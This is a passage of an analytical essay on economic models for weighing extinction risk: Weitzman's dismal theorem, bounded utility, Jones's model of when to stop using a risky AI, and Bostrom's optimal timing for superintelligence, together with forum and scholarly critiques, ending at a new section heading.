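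CRRA utility with gamma above 1 has no lower bound, so at some low level of consumption life is no better than destruction. Weitzman treats this level as a floor. When gamma is 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ) of present consumption. In the running example, λ is 1.5, so the floor is 40%. Weitzman puts the VSL very roughly at 100 times consumption per person, which makes λ about 100 and the floor about 1%. If civilisation is worth ten times as much per person, the floor is about 0.1%.

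He then asks how much consumption we should give up now to guarantee one extra unit in about two centuries. When gamma is 2, an extra unit is worth 10,000 times as much as it is now if consumption falls to 1% of its present level, and a million times as much if it falls to 0.1%. Without discounting, a one-in-a-million chance of consumption falling to the floor adds 0.01 units to the amount we should give up now if λ is 100, 1 unit if λ is 1,000, and 100 units if λ is 10,000.

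According to Weitzman's "dismal theorem", this price grows without limit as λ does. Consumption is less likely to fall to a lower floor, but the probability declines too slowly to stop the price from rising. Suppose a fall to 0.01% of present consumption is a thousand times less likely than a fall to 1%. An extra unit is worth 10,000 times more at the lower level, so the rarer disaster adds ten times as much to the price. Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed. Weitzman thinks fat tails are almost unavoidable, because we have seen too few extreme events to know how likely they are. He guessed, very crudely, that warming had a 5% chance of eventually exceeding 10°C and a 1% chance of exceeding 20°C.

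The theorem assumes that the possible loss is unlimited. If we measure utility in units of present consumption, the loss from destruction equals λ, so letting λ grow without limit makes the loss do the same. For any fixed λ, the total sacrifice is modest. A one-in-a-million chance of destruction is an expected loss of 0.0001 units when λ is 100 and 0.001 units when λ is 1,000, so in either case society should give up no more than about 0.1% of its consumption to remove the danger. The price Weitzman calculates is high only for the first small amount of future consumption, because a little more lifts people well above the floor.

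### Restoring a lower bound

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, gives an example of what happens without a lower bound on utility. Suppose an asteroid might reduce everyone's consumption to zero, and we could deflect it for $10 trillion. Under CRRA utility with gamma above 1, we should pay no matter how small the chance of a collision, even one in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus would instead treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad, just as health economists give a finite value to preventing a death. If we value each of eight billion lives at $10 million, the loss is $80,000 trillion, and deflecting the asteroid is worth $10 trillion only if the chance of a collision is above one in 8,000.

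*Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy* (Arrow and Priebsch, 2014) gives a more theoretical reason for bounding utility. If a gamble has infinite expected utility, adding even the slightest chance of it to a bad option makes that option better than a good one, which violates the axioms of expected utility theory. We must either exclude such gambles or bound utility, and Arrow and Priebsch propose utility functions with both upper and lower bounds.

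No CRRA utility function has both an upper and a lower bound. It has only an upper bound if gamma is above 1, only a lower bound if gamma is below 1, and neither if gamma is exactly 1. To get both, gamma has to start low and rise with consumption, a pattern Kenneth Arrow proposed in 1965. One such function gives a utility of 100c/(c + ⅔). The person in the running example would then have a utility of 60 now, could never exceed 100, and would fall to 0 with no consumption. Gamma is close to 0 for the very poor, 1.2 at present and almost 2 for the very rich.

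This function belongs to a family that Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, recommends for the same purpose. Weitzman had already objected that a lower bound only replaces infinity with a large number, which depends on where we put the bound. Millner shows the objection is partly right. In his example, Weitzman's price changes by a factor of about 100 million as one parameter goes from 0.001 to 1, but it hardly changes above 1. He adds that once utility has bounds, sufficiently unlikely outcomes no longer affect which of two policies is better.

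Other economists had dismissed the theorem because placing an infinite value on the first unit of consumption sent to the future doesn't mean that we should give up everything. Millner replies that they assume we can send consumption to the future for certain. If even the strictest climate policy leaves some chance that consumption falls to zero, expected welfare may be infinitely bad under every policy. The theorem then gives no guidance, for the same reason Rendall gave when objecting to an infinite loss.

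Even if every individual's utility has a lower bound, society's may not. Suppose half the population would assign zero consumption a utility of −3, a quarter −9, an eighth −27 and so on. The average falls without limit as the series continues. In a population of about eight billion, it would be roughly −1.9 million, and a third of that would come from one extremely cautious person. Millner proves a similar result for a planner who adds up utilities as Harsanyi recommends, and concludes that a tiny, very cautious minority could dominate decisions about a shared risk. This seems to be a reason to doubt that we can put everyone's utility on one scale by taking it directly from their choices.

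Millner also points out that consumption cannot approach zero without people dying, whereas Weitzman's formula includes only the average person. He prefers to multiply the number of people by how far their utility exceeds a critical level, below which adding a person makes the world worse. With a critical level of 20 in the running example, each future person adds 40 now and would add 80 after a win, while extinction still gives 0. The collective threshold for a gamble with their existence is then 40/80, or 50%, so subtracting the critical level makes extinction less of a loss.

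### When to stop a dangerous source of growth

Jones considers cases where a society might risk extinction to become much richer. He imagines an artificial intelligence (AI) that raises consumption at a rate g for as long as people use it but carries a yearly risk δ (delta) of killing everyone. After T years of use, consumption per person has grown from c₀ to c = c₀ × e^(gT), and the probability of survival is e^(−δT). For simplicity, he assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, and that survivors then consume the same amount every year forever.

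With N people and a discount rate ρ (rho), the social planner chooses T to maximise

e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c),

where u(c) is the utility of a year of life and extinction counts as 0. One more year of use has a probability δ of destroying u(c) and raises utility by g × c × u′(c) if everyone survives. The planner should therefore stop when the two are equal, which happens when

v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ.

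Here v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, about six times annual consumption of $40,000. As people get richer, v rises, because an extra year is worth more to them and extra money is worth less.

The factor N/ρ multiplies both the gain and the loss, so it doesn't affect when to stop. Everyone shares both the higher consumption and the risk, and the higher consumption lasts as long as the future that extinction would destroy. Society therefore chooses as one representative person would. The earlier discussion of legacy covered this case, in which a prize helps future people as much as those alive now.

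If g is 10% and δ is 1%, the planner should continue until v reaches 10. If gamma is 1, v is 6 + ln(c), so consumption has to rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years. If gamma is 2, v is 7c − 1, so consumption has to rise by only 57%, which takes four and a half years.

| Gamma | Years of use | Consumption after a win | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times present | 33% |
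| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead, g/δ is 5, which is below v's current value of 6, so the planner should never start, whichever curve is right. Jones made up both risks for illustration, and neither can be ruled out with much confidence, so under log utility the best decision could plausibly be anything from 40 years of use to none.

These results assume average American consumption. With gamma at 2, a person who lives on $20,000 a year has a v of 2.5 and should accept the AI at a yearly risk of 2%, keeping it running for more than five years, for a total risk of about 10%. A person who lives on $80,000 has a v of 13 and should refuse even at 1%. Jones notes that the poor have more to gain, so a planner who uses American values of v for a worldwide risk is adopting an attitude to risk that most of the world may not share.

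The same curve gives absurd results for the very poor. With gamma at 2, the utility of a year of life is 7 − 1/c, which is negative when consumption is below a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700. This implies that people who live on $5,000 a year would be better off dead. The mistake does not affect Jones's examples, where consumption can only rise, but a planner who applied the same curve to a collapse might prefer extinction to a world of poor survivors.

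### Growth that would happen anyway

The stopping rule also assumes that consumption stays constant once people stop using the AI. Suppose it instead grows at 2% a year, and the planner discounts later years at 2%. Under log utility, the planner should then stop after 30 years instead of 40, at a total risk of 26%. With a discount rate of 1%, the planner should stop after 20 years, and with a rate of 0.5% should never start. The discount rate no longer cancels out, because people would also become rich without the AI if they waited long enough.

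If gamma is 2 and the economy would grow without the AI, using the AI is worthwhile only when the discount rate is above 3.5%. At a rate of 2%, one year of use would raise the value of the future by about 2.5 units but carry an expected loss of 3.25 units. The 4% risk in the table is therefore acceptable only if the economy has no other way to grow.

Jones has a second model that includes ordinary growth and treats the AI as a single decision. Without it, consumption grows at 2% a year. With it, consumption grows much faster forever, but there is a one-off risk of extinction when people first switch it on. The planner should accept a risk of up to

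δ* = 1 − (value of the future without AI) / (value of the future with AI).

This is the threshold formula with extinction at 0.

### Infinite consumption

The most extreme prize Jones considers is immediate infinite consumption. With gamma at 2, a year of life is worth 6 now and cannot be worth more than 7. If nothing would improve without the AI, the threshold would be 1/7, or 14%. The running example has a threshold of 40% on the same kind of curve because its v is 1.5 instead of 6, so the person starts proportionally further from the upper bound.

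But ordinary growth gradually closes the gap to the bound. Jones assumes that each later year counts for 2% less than the one before. Half of this comes from a 1% yearly death rate and half from impatience, after an allowance for births. At this rate, a gap that stayed at 1 forever would have a present value of 1/0.02 = 50. With consumption growing at 2%, the gap also shrinks by 2% a year, so its present value is only 1/0.04 = 25. The threshold for infinite consumption is therefore half as large:

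1/7 × 1/2 = 7.1%.

We can check this by adding up the value of the whole future. A future at the upper bound is worth 7/0.02 = 350, and the future without AI is worth 350 − 25 = 325, so the threshold is 25/350, or about 7.1%. If the AI brings growth of 10% instead of infinite consumption, the future is worth 341.7 and the threshold is 4.9%. Infinite wealth is only slightly better than fast growth because fast growth brings people close to the bound within a few decades.

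| Gamma | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If gamma is 1 or lower, infinite consumption brings infinite utility, and the planner should accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and takes it as a reason to use a higher gamma. This is reasonable, but the choice of gamma then partly reflects a judgement about extinction, so the model can't be independent evidence for that judgement.

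### Longer lives and later generations

The last column of the table shows the effect of an AI that also halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year. Each year then counts for only 1.5% less than the one before, so a future at the bound is worth 7/0.015 = 467 instead of 350. With growth of 10%, the future is worth 458, and the threshold is 1 − 325/458, or 29%. An AI that halved the death rate without raising growth would have a threshold of 26%, so almost all of the increase comes from longer lives.

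The upper bound on the utility of consumption does not limit the utility people can gain by living longer. Someone close to the bound would gain little from more money but almost 7 units of utility from another year of life. Jones says that lower mortality is in the same units as the risk of extinction, since both change how much life there will be. Nick Bostrom's model also starts from the prospect of longer life.

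Whether greater concern for later generations makes the planner more cautious depends on what the AI offers. Jones lowers the discount rate so that, without the AI, each year counts for only 0.55% less than the one before. With gamma at 2, the highest extinction risk the planner would accept for infinite consumption then falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. Ordinary growth would make later generations almost as well off, so the AI mainly helps the next few generations, while extinction would take everything from all of them. The acceptable risk approaches zero as the discount rate does.

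If the AI also halves the death rate, the lower discount rate raises the threshold from 30% to 91%. Each later year then counts for only 0.05% less than the one before, so the future is worth about 11 times as much as without the AI. Every later generation benefits from the lower death rate, which ordinary growth does not provide.

The 91% threshold is hard to interpret as a measure of the value of longer lives alone, because Jones holds the birth rate constant. A lower death rate then makes the population grow faster forever, so much of the gain comes from additional people. Jones answers that the threshold is still large when the number of births is fixed. If every generation lives 200 years instead of 100 and nobody discounts the future, the planner should accept an extinction risk of up to 50%. Fixing the number of births therefore removes the endless extra growth and lowers the threshold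 considerably.

harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, tries to limit the effect of a growing population by letting extra people count for less. If AI brings infinite consumption and raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the threshold is 52% when everyone counts equally, 36% when value rises with the logarithm of the population and 8% under a more sharply curved function. The logarithmic version isn't reliable. It sets today's population to 1, whose logarithm is 0, so the people alive now add nothing to the total, and it counts extinction as 0 even though the logarithm falls without limit as the population approaches zero.

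### A common risk and the option to wait

Jones ends the paper with a caveat to all these numbers. His planner, like Harsanyi's, treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of human extinction. Jones accepts that many people see the two differently and that their view could lead to lower thresholds.

One way to include that view is to add the value of a legacy. Suppose people value what will outlast them as much as their present lives, so that it adds 6 to the value of every year and would be lost only in extinction. If AI leaves this legacy unchanged, the threshold for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% (25/350) to 3.8% (25/650). But the planner already counts the welfare of future people, so the added value should include only what living people care about beyond that welfare.

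Jones also mentions that it may be best to delay using the AI if safety research can lower the risk, and his second model lets us calculate how long to wait. Suppose the AI would bring permanent growth of 10% at a one-off extinction risk of 4%, and research reduces this risk by about 10% a year. With gamma at 2, using the AI now is better than never using it, since 4% is below the threshold of 4.9%, but waiting about 11 years, until the risk has fallen to 1.3%, is better still. Under log utility, the planner should use the AI immediately, because a year without fast growth lowers expected welfare more than a year of research raises it.

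The threshold compares taking the gamble with never taking it, so a risk below the threshold is not enough to justify taking the gamble now. With gamma at 2, the best time to start is when the risk is about a quarter of the threshold.

### Paying to reduce the risk

In a later paper, Jones reverses the question and asks how much society should pay to lower the risk. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones has two kinds of disaster in mind: someone could use AI to make a virus that kills everyone, or a superintelligent AI could itself kill everyone, perhaps without malice.

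Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts with the official value of a life in the United States, about $10 million. This makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. Jones spreads this over two decades and concludes that spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how effective the spending is. If the spending removed only a fifth of the risk, the same arithmetic would support about 1% a year. In his full model, spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if future generations are given no weight.

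Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. The comparison also suggests that societies may pay less than the official price. Since GDP per person is below $100,000, the country gave up less than $4,000 per person. If the response had removed the whole risk, the price would have been at most $1.3 million per expected death prevented. It would reach $10 million only if the response removed no more than about 13% of the risk. At $1.3 million, a 1% risk of extinction would justify spending about 0.7% of GDP a year over two decades.

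The choice of gamma matters much less for paying to remove a risk than for accepting one. To remove a 1% risk of death, a person whose v is 6 should give up 5.8% of their consumption for the rest of their life if gamma is 1, and 5.7% if gamma is 2. To remove a 10% risk, they should give up 45% if gamma is 1 and 37.5% if gamma is 2. Gamma matters less here because paying for safety keeps people fairly close to their current consumption, where the utility curves are similar.

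### How much depends on the curve

The threshold for infinite consumption has a simple formula when the death rate stays the same. With ordinary growth and the total discount rate both at 2%, it is

δ* = 1 / (1 + (γ − 1) × v) × 1/γ.

| Gamma | v = 3 | v = 6 | v = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 70% | 57% | 41% |
| 1.5 | 27% | 17% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| 3 | 4.8% | 2.6% | 1.3% |

Doubling the value of life lowers the threshold by at most half, whereas raising gamma from 1.1 to 3 divides it by more than 20 when v is 6. Economists have not settled on a value of gamma within this range. Weitzman considers 2 plausible, while harsimony cites measurements of around 1.5. Moving from 2 to 1.5 raises the threshold from 7.1% to 17%.

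Better data could narrow the range somewhat, since the curves differ in how fast VSL rises with income. Starting from a v of 6, doubling a person's consumption should multiply their VSL by 2.2 if gamma is 1, by 4.3 if gamma is 2 and by 8.5 if gamma is 3. But rich and poor people differ in other ways that affect what they pay for safety, so comparing them wouldn't isolate the effect of consumption. The data also wouldn't cover levels of consumption far above those of the richest people in the sample.

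That gap in the evidence is less serious than it looks. Suppose gamma is 2 up to ten times present consumption and 1 beyond it. Utility then has no upper bound, so infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. But a year of life at ten times present consumption is worth 6.9, and utility rises so slowly after that that it reaches 12, twice its value at present consumption, only at about 10^23 times the present level. Even if nothing would improve without the gamble, no smaller increase in consumption could justify a 50% risk of extinction. For any increase in wealth that people could plausibly achieve, the rate at which utility flattens over the first tenfold rise matters much more than whether utility has an upper bound.

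## Models of longer life against extinction

Extra wealth is worth less to people as they get richer, but extra years of life may keep their value for longer. That is why Jones's planner, with gamma at 2, would accept a much larger risk of extinction for a halved death rate than for infinite consumption. In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) treats longer life as the main benefit. He counts only people alive today, although much of his earlier work stressed the enormous number of future people whom extinction would prevent from existing.

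### Surgery for a fatal condition

Some critics compare developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky surgery on a patient with severe heart disease who can expect to live only a few more months. The operation might kill the patient at once, but if it succeeds, they gain many healthy years. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day and that the rest of us will die within decades. Superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing.

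The comparison fits each person better than it fits humanity, because everyone now alive has a fatal condition, but humanity can outlive them.

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Global life expectancy at birth is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, so he gives the average person 40 more years. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 0.07% chance of dying each year. If new medicine kept everyone at that level, they would live for another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone immediately. Launching raises life expectancy if

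(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1%.

This is the threshold formula with utility measured in years of life. The threshold depends heavily on the size of the gain. If a win raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

In a forum discussion of the paper, Bostrom said it would be highly misleading to conclude that a 97% risk is acceptable. The figure is only the risk above which launching no longer raises life expectancy under the paper's assumptions. It does not account for differences between people or the possibility that later years are worth less than earlier ones. The paper also says that its models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

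### How long to wait

A patient might put off an operation until a better surgeon is available. Bostrom includes this option by supposing that research makes the launch safer every year, while people keep dying of ordinary causes. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), p₀ the initial risk that launching kills everyone, and r the rate at which that risk falls. If the launch takes place after t years, a person's life expectancy is

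E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

The first term is the time they can expect to live before the launch. The second is their chance of still being alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years they would then gain. Life expectancy is highest if the launch takes place as soon as the remaining risk is no more than

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

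Suppose the risk is 19% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting another year lowers it by about two percentage points. But each person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, and launching now would have had an 81% chance of saving them, so waiting also lowers their chance of being saved by about two percentage points. These effects roughly cancel out, and further delay does more harm than good.

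The table gives this limit for several rates of progress, with the waits reported in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk is below | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
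| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The wait is longest when research makes slow but useful progress, because there is no reason to wait if it makes none, and the wait is short if it is very fast. For a starting risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, the formula gives a wait of about 31 years, so the 14 years in Bostrom's table must be a mistake.

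The model's rule sets a limit on risk rather than a length of delay. As long as average life expectancy stays at 40 years, the limit stays the same and the risk falls towards it. This answers a reader on the forum who worried that the model would recommend a delay every time someone consulted it, so the launch would never happen.

### Hurry first, then pause

Safety research may speed up once researchers have the finished system to study. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, superintelligence becomes available in five years, and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. The risk then falls at 70% a year for about four months, at 25% a year for the following year, and more slowly after that. Over these 16 months, it falls by almost half. If the risk is 50% today, the best plan is to launch 16 months after the system becomes available.

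If developers could build the system immediately, the best policy in the model would be to skip the first five years and then pause for the same 16 months. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". People would get the benefits five years sooner, but the risk at launch would be 26% instead of 20%.

The plan depends on a successful pause. Bostrom writes that it is unclear which developer is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months, so a 16-month pause would require competitors or governments to cooperate. Developers who hurried and then failed to pause would launch at a 50% risk, compared with 39% if they had neither hurried nor paused. He also warns that a badly designed pause could move the work to less careful countries or become permanent.

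### Discounting and better lives

The 97% threshold and the waiting times in the table assume that a year of life a thousand years from now is worth as much as next year. The scenarios with a pause already discount later years and allow for extra years of life being worth less. With Bostrom's standard discount rate of 3% a year, the 40 years people expect count as only 18, and the 1,400 years count as 33. The threshold for launching now or never falls from 97% to 44%. Even an endless life would count as only slightly more than 33 years, so no extension of life could justify a risk above about 45%. A discount rate therefore has the same effect as an upper bound on the utility of a long life.

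If life after a successful launch were twice as good, the threshold would rise further, to 72%. Greater improvements would raise it more, but they matter less when people can wait for the risk to fall. If the risk falls by 10% a year, an immediate launch is never optimal in the model at a risk above 34%, however good life afterwards would be, because people can get nearly the same benefit later with a better chance of surviving.

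Bostrom then considers the possibility that extra life becomes less valuable as people have more of it. He applies CRRA utility to discounted, quality-weighted years of life, with gamma set at 0.26, a typical value in health economics, which means raising the number of years to the power 0.74. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, the highest acceptable risk falls from 72% to 61%. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait rises from 6.7 to 8.4 years. He concludes that even substantial risk aversion doesn't radically change the results.

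### How quickly extra years lose value

A gamma of 0.26 gives a curve with no upper bound. Nobody has lived for 1,400 years, so the evidence for this value comes from much shorter lives. To see how much the choice of curve matters, we can compare two curves without discounting. Bostrom does not make this comparison, and his 0.26 describes discounted years, so applying it to undiscounted years is only a test.

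The first curve is years^0.74. The second is 1 − e^(−years/40), which has an upper bound of 1. On the second curve, a person with 40 years left has a utility of 0.63, about as close to the bound as the person in the running example. The table gives the highest risk of death each person should accept for a longer life.

| Years left after a win | Every year counts equally | years^0.74 | 1 − e^(−years/40) |
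|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 40% | 27% |
| 200 | 80% | 70% | 36% |
| 1,400 | 97% | 93% | 37% |
| Without limit | approaches 100% | approaches 100% | approaches 37% |

Bostrom supports diminishing value with the observation that few people would toss a coin between immediate death and doubling their remaining life. Both curves imply refusing this bet, since both give a threshold below 50% for 80 years. Anyone whose extra years lose value at any rate should refuse it, so a refusal gives no reason to prefer the curve that leads to 93% over the curve that leads to 37%. We would learn more by asking whether people would accept a one-in-three risk of death for the same gain, which is worthwhile on the 93% curve but not on the 37% curve. But we would still learn little about the value of the thousandth year.

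A bounded curve can also give a high threshold. Bostrom tests one that flattens much more slowly, as if the 40 in the formula were replaced with 250. For ordinary years, this gives a threshold of 85%. The threshold depends on how close 40 more years already brings someone to the bound, and there is little evidence about that.

The bounded curve, which gives 37%, is not especially extreme, since it is equivalent to discounting later years at 2.5% a year, less than Bostrom's standard rate. The table treats lifespans as certain, but in Bostrom's timing model they vary, and someone who expects 40 more years might die tomorrow. Allowing for this raises the threshold on the bounded curve from 37% to 49% and leaves the threshold on the first curve at 93%.

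So far the person has no legacy. Suppose they value what will outlast them as much as their present life, and a win adds nothing to it. On the bounded curve, with fixed lifespans again, the threshold falls from 37% to

(1 − 0.632) / (1 + 0.632) = 22.5%.

On the first curve, the threshold falls only from 93% to 87%. The longer life is worth almost 14 present lives on that curve, so the legacy would have to be worth about 43 present lives to lower the threshold to 22.5%. The legacy's effect therefore depends on how much a person expects to gain from living for centuries.

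The threshold also depends on how long people would live without the gamble. If ordinary medicine would eventually let people live for 200 years, the threshold for reaching 1,400 years would still be 76% on the first curve but only 0.7% on the bounded one. Several forum critics complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such medicine is, though he does model its effects. In one scenario with an initial risk of 80%, the best pause rises from about 6 years to 18 if the ordinary death rate falls to 1/1,400. In the discussion, he agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but thought that progress had been slow so far.

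### Old and young, rich and poor

Individual life expectancies vary widely around the 40-year average. Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill, poor or miserable should usually want an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and more to gain. The old and the ill also have less time to wait for better odds.

We can use his formula to compare someone who expects to live for 10 more years with someone who expects to live for 60. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. The older person should want to launch after about four months, when the risk is still 48%. The younger person should wait almost 13 years, until the risk has fallen to 13%. The older person has only a 28% chance of living that long.

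Some views of justice give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, and Bostrom thinks these views favor an earlier launch. He considers the objection that poor countries have younger populations, whose members can wait longer. Life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years higher in rich countries than in poor ones. The gap is smaller when we compare how many years the people now living there have left, but poorer people still tend to have fewer.

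Giving extra weight to the worst off would bring the launch forward. Buchak and Pettigrew instead give special importance to people who would refuse a risk. In Bostrom's model, those people are mostly young and comfortable, and giving them extra weight would delay the launch, although both weightings can sound like ways of protecting the vulnerable.

Bostrom also discusses the "full cup" view, on which dying before about 70 is bad but living much longer adds little. It would favour the young, who might lose the normal lifespan that the old have already had, so it would considerably lengthen the best wait. He thinks the view seems attractive only because old age now brings illness and loneliness. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value the time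 they have left, but it doesn't show that a further thousand years would be worth much more than a further hundred, which the high thresholds require.

### Grandchildren, grandparents and people not yet born

Bostrom thinks care for relatives may come to "roughly a wash", because an old person might want to delay the launch for their grandchildren's sake, while a young person might want to hurry it for their grandparents'.

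Under the bounded curve, for example, if the choice is to launch now or never, a grandmother with 10 years left should accept a risk of up to 78%, and her grandchild, with 60 years left, should accept up to 22%. If each cares about the other as much as about themselves, both should accept up to 50%.

But this covers only living relatives. Suppose they both also care about unborn descendants, value them as much as one present life of 40 years, and expect a win to make no difference to them. The threshold then falls to 38% for both. Unborn descendants count only against an early launch. A grandparent may die if the launch is late, but someone due to be born in 2060 loses nothing if the launch takes place in 2055 instead of 2030, and may never exist if it goes wrong.

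Bostrom mentions in a footnote that people may care about future generations, but he leaves this out of his calculations. One forum reader tested the effect by assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for everyone who comes later. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, people who care only about their own life expectancy should wait about 9 years and launch at a risk of 32%, which gives them 774 more years on average. People willing to give up a tenth of those years could wait about 22 years, which would halve the risk to 16%.

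### Binder's model of humanity's survival

Bostrom cites an earlier model, which Binder published in 2021, that counts only the survival of humanity. Ordinary deaths do not matter in this model. Waiting is costly because something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered disease, might cause extinction before superintelligence can help to prevent it. If d is the yearly risk of such a disaster, the launch should take place when its own risk has fallen to

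d/(d + r).

This is almost the same as Bostrom's formula, with humanity's yearly risk of extinction in place of each person's yearly risk of death. Suppose the risk from launching starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. If the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, humanity should wait about 38 years, until the risk is just under 1%. On Bostrom's assumptions, people should launch after about 9 years, at a risk of 19%. Someone who cares about both their own life and humanity's survival should presumably choose something in between.

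Binder also concludes that selfish people and governments would accept too much risk, because they usually face a greater risk of being destroyed than humanity as a whole does. A government that put its own risk of destruction at 1% a year would launch at a risk of about 9%, nearly ten times the level that is best for humanity.

Binder adds that sharing a safety technique could therefore increase the danger if it lowers the risk enough to tempt a selfish actor to launch, but not enough to make the launch good for humanity. Suppose a technique cuts the risk from 25% to 15%, and an actor with a 2.5% yearly risk of death launches immediately. Without the technique, the actor would have waited about two and a half years and launched at a 19% risk. The technique does harm only if others would have used that time to stop the launch or make it much safer.

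### Is it reasonable to count only the living?

Many forum critics objected to the person-affecting view behind Bostrom's results. This view gives full weight to everyone alive, so one critic was unfair to compare it to advising someone who doesn't mind killing others to save their own life. A better objection is that living people care about more than how long and how well they and their relatives live. They may want humanity to continue, or want to live in a world they understand. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström makes a similar complaint, doubting that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. This is a guess, but Bostrom offers no survey to contradict it.

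Bostrom replied on the forum that he doesn't think the person-affecting view is correct all things considered. He sees it as one part of a more complex ethical view, and thinks each part's implications are worth working out. He had already written several papers on the opposite approach, which counts all future people. He also argued that governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live, since they spend little on problems such as nuclear waste and often leave debts to later generations.

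Another participant defended the premise more strongly. He thought most people care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends, and took falling birth rates as a sign that they care little about distant descendants. He argued that if we count every possible future person equally, the billions of people alive today barely affect the total. He admitted that his case for faster AI development depended largely on his belief that the risk is low, but said he would reject that way of counting either way.

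This is a reasonable objection to giving future people so much weight that nothing else matters, but it doesn't justify giving them no weight. People can have few children, and governments can neglect the distant future, without being indifferent to extinction. Even a legacy worth no more than one present life lowered the threshold on the bounded curve from 37% to 22.5%.

Other critics thought the model was too optimistic about failure. A badly designed superintelligence, or one that served only a few powerful people, might keep everyone else in misery instead of killing them. If failure meant a life as bad as the present one is good, the threshold on the bounded curve would again be 22.5%, even for someone with no legacy.

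### Killing most people so that a few can live longer

In a footnote, Bostrom says that his probability of extinction can also stand for the expected share of the population that the launch would kill. One forum critic used this to compare two deals. The first kills 97% of people and gives the other 3% 1,400 more years of life. The second carries a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years. Measured by average life expectancy, the two are equally good. Most people would find the first deal horrible, but the second seems even worse to anyone who cares about future generations, because the survivors of the first could have children and rebuild. The critic added that the same comparison applies to the later models, with a lower percentage.

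Bostrom replied that killing people at random may differ morally from allowing a technology to continue, even if the expected outcomes are the same. He added that the first deal leaves some people with enormously long lives and others dead, which is bad if we care about inequality.

Both replies have some force. On Fleurbaey's rule, for example, a shared gamble is better than a certain loss of the same average size, because everyone ends up equal. So we can condemn the killing without condemning the gamble as strongly. But neither reply addresses the point about future generations, which the model leaves out.

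### The patient's consent

The surgery comparison also raises the question of consent. One forum critic complained that in Bostrom's model a social planner, not the patient, decides when to operate. Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should have the support of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

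He also accuses Bostrom of preparing a "motte-and-bailey" defence, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. He argues that readers will remember the comparison of superintelligence to life-saving surgery, but that Bostrom can answer objections by saying he was only working out what one ethical view implies. The paper does state its limits clearly. In the forum version, Bostrom adds that other important factors would affect the best timing, and that the analysis of extinction risk he had planned "might never get done".

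Häggström's worry about how people will use the paper is still reasonable. In issue 445 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) summarized it under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". Bostrom's models support that conclusion only for people who value their extra centuries highly and place little value on anyone born later.

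## Decisions taken under a stated risk of global catastrophe

Bostrom's planner knows the risk and has a formula for the highest level worth accepting. Physicists have had much less information when deciding whether to run experiments that might, in theory, destroy the world. They went ahead with the first atomic bomb test in 1945 and, since 2000, with particle colliders of record power.

### Could the bomb ignite the air?

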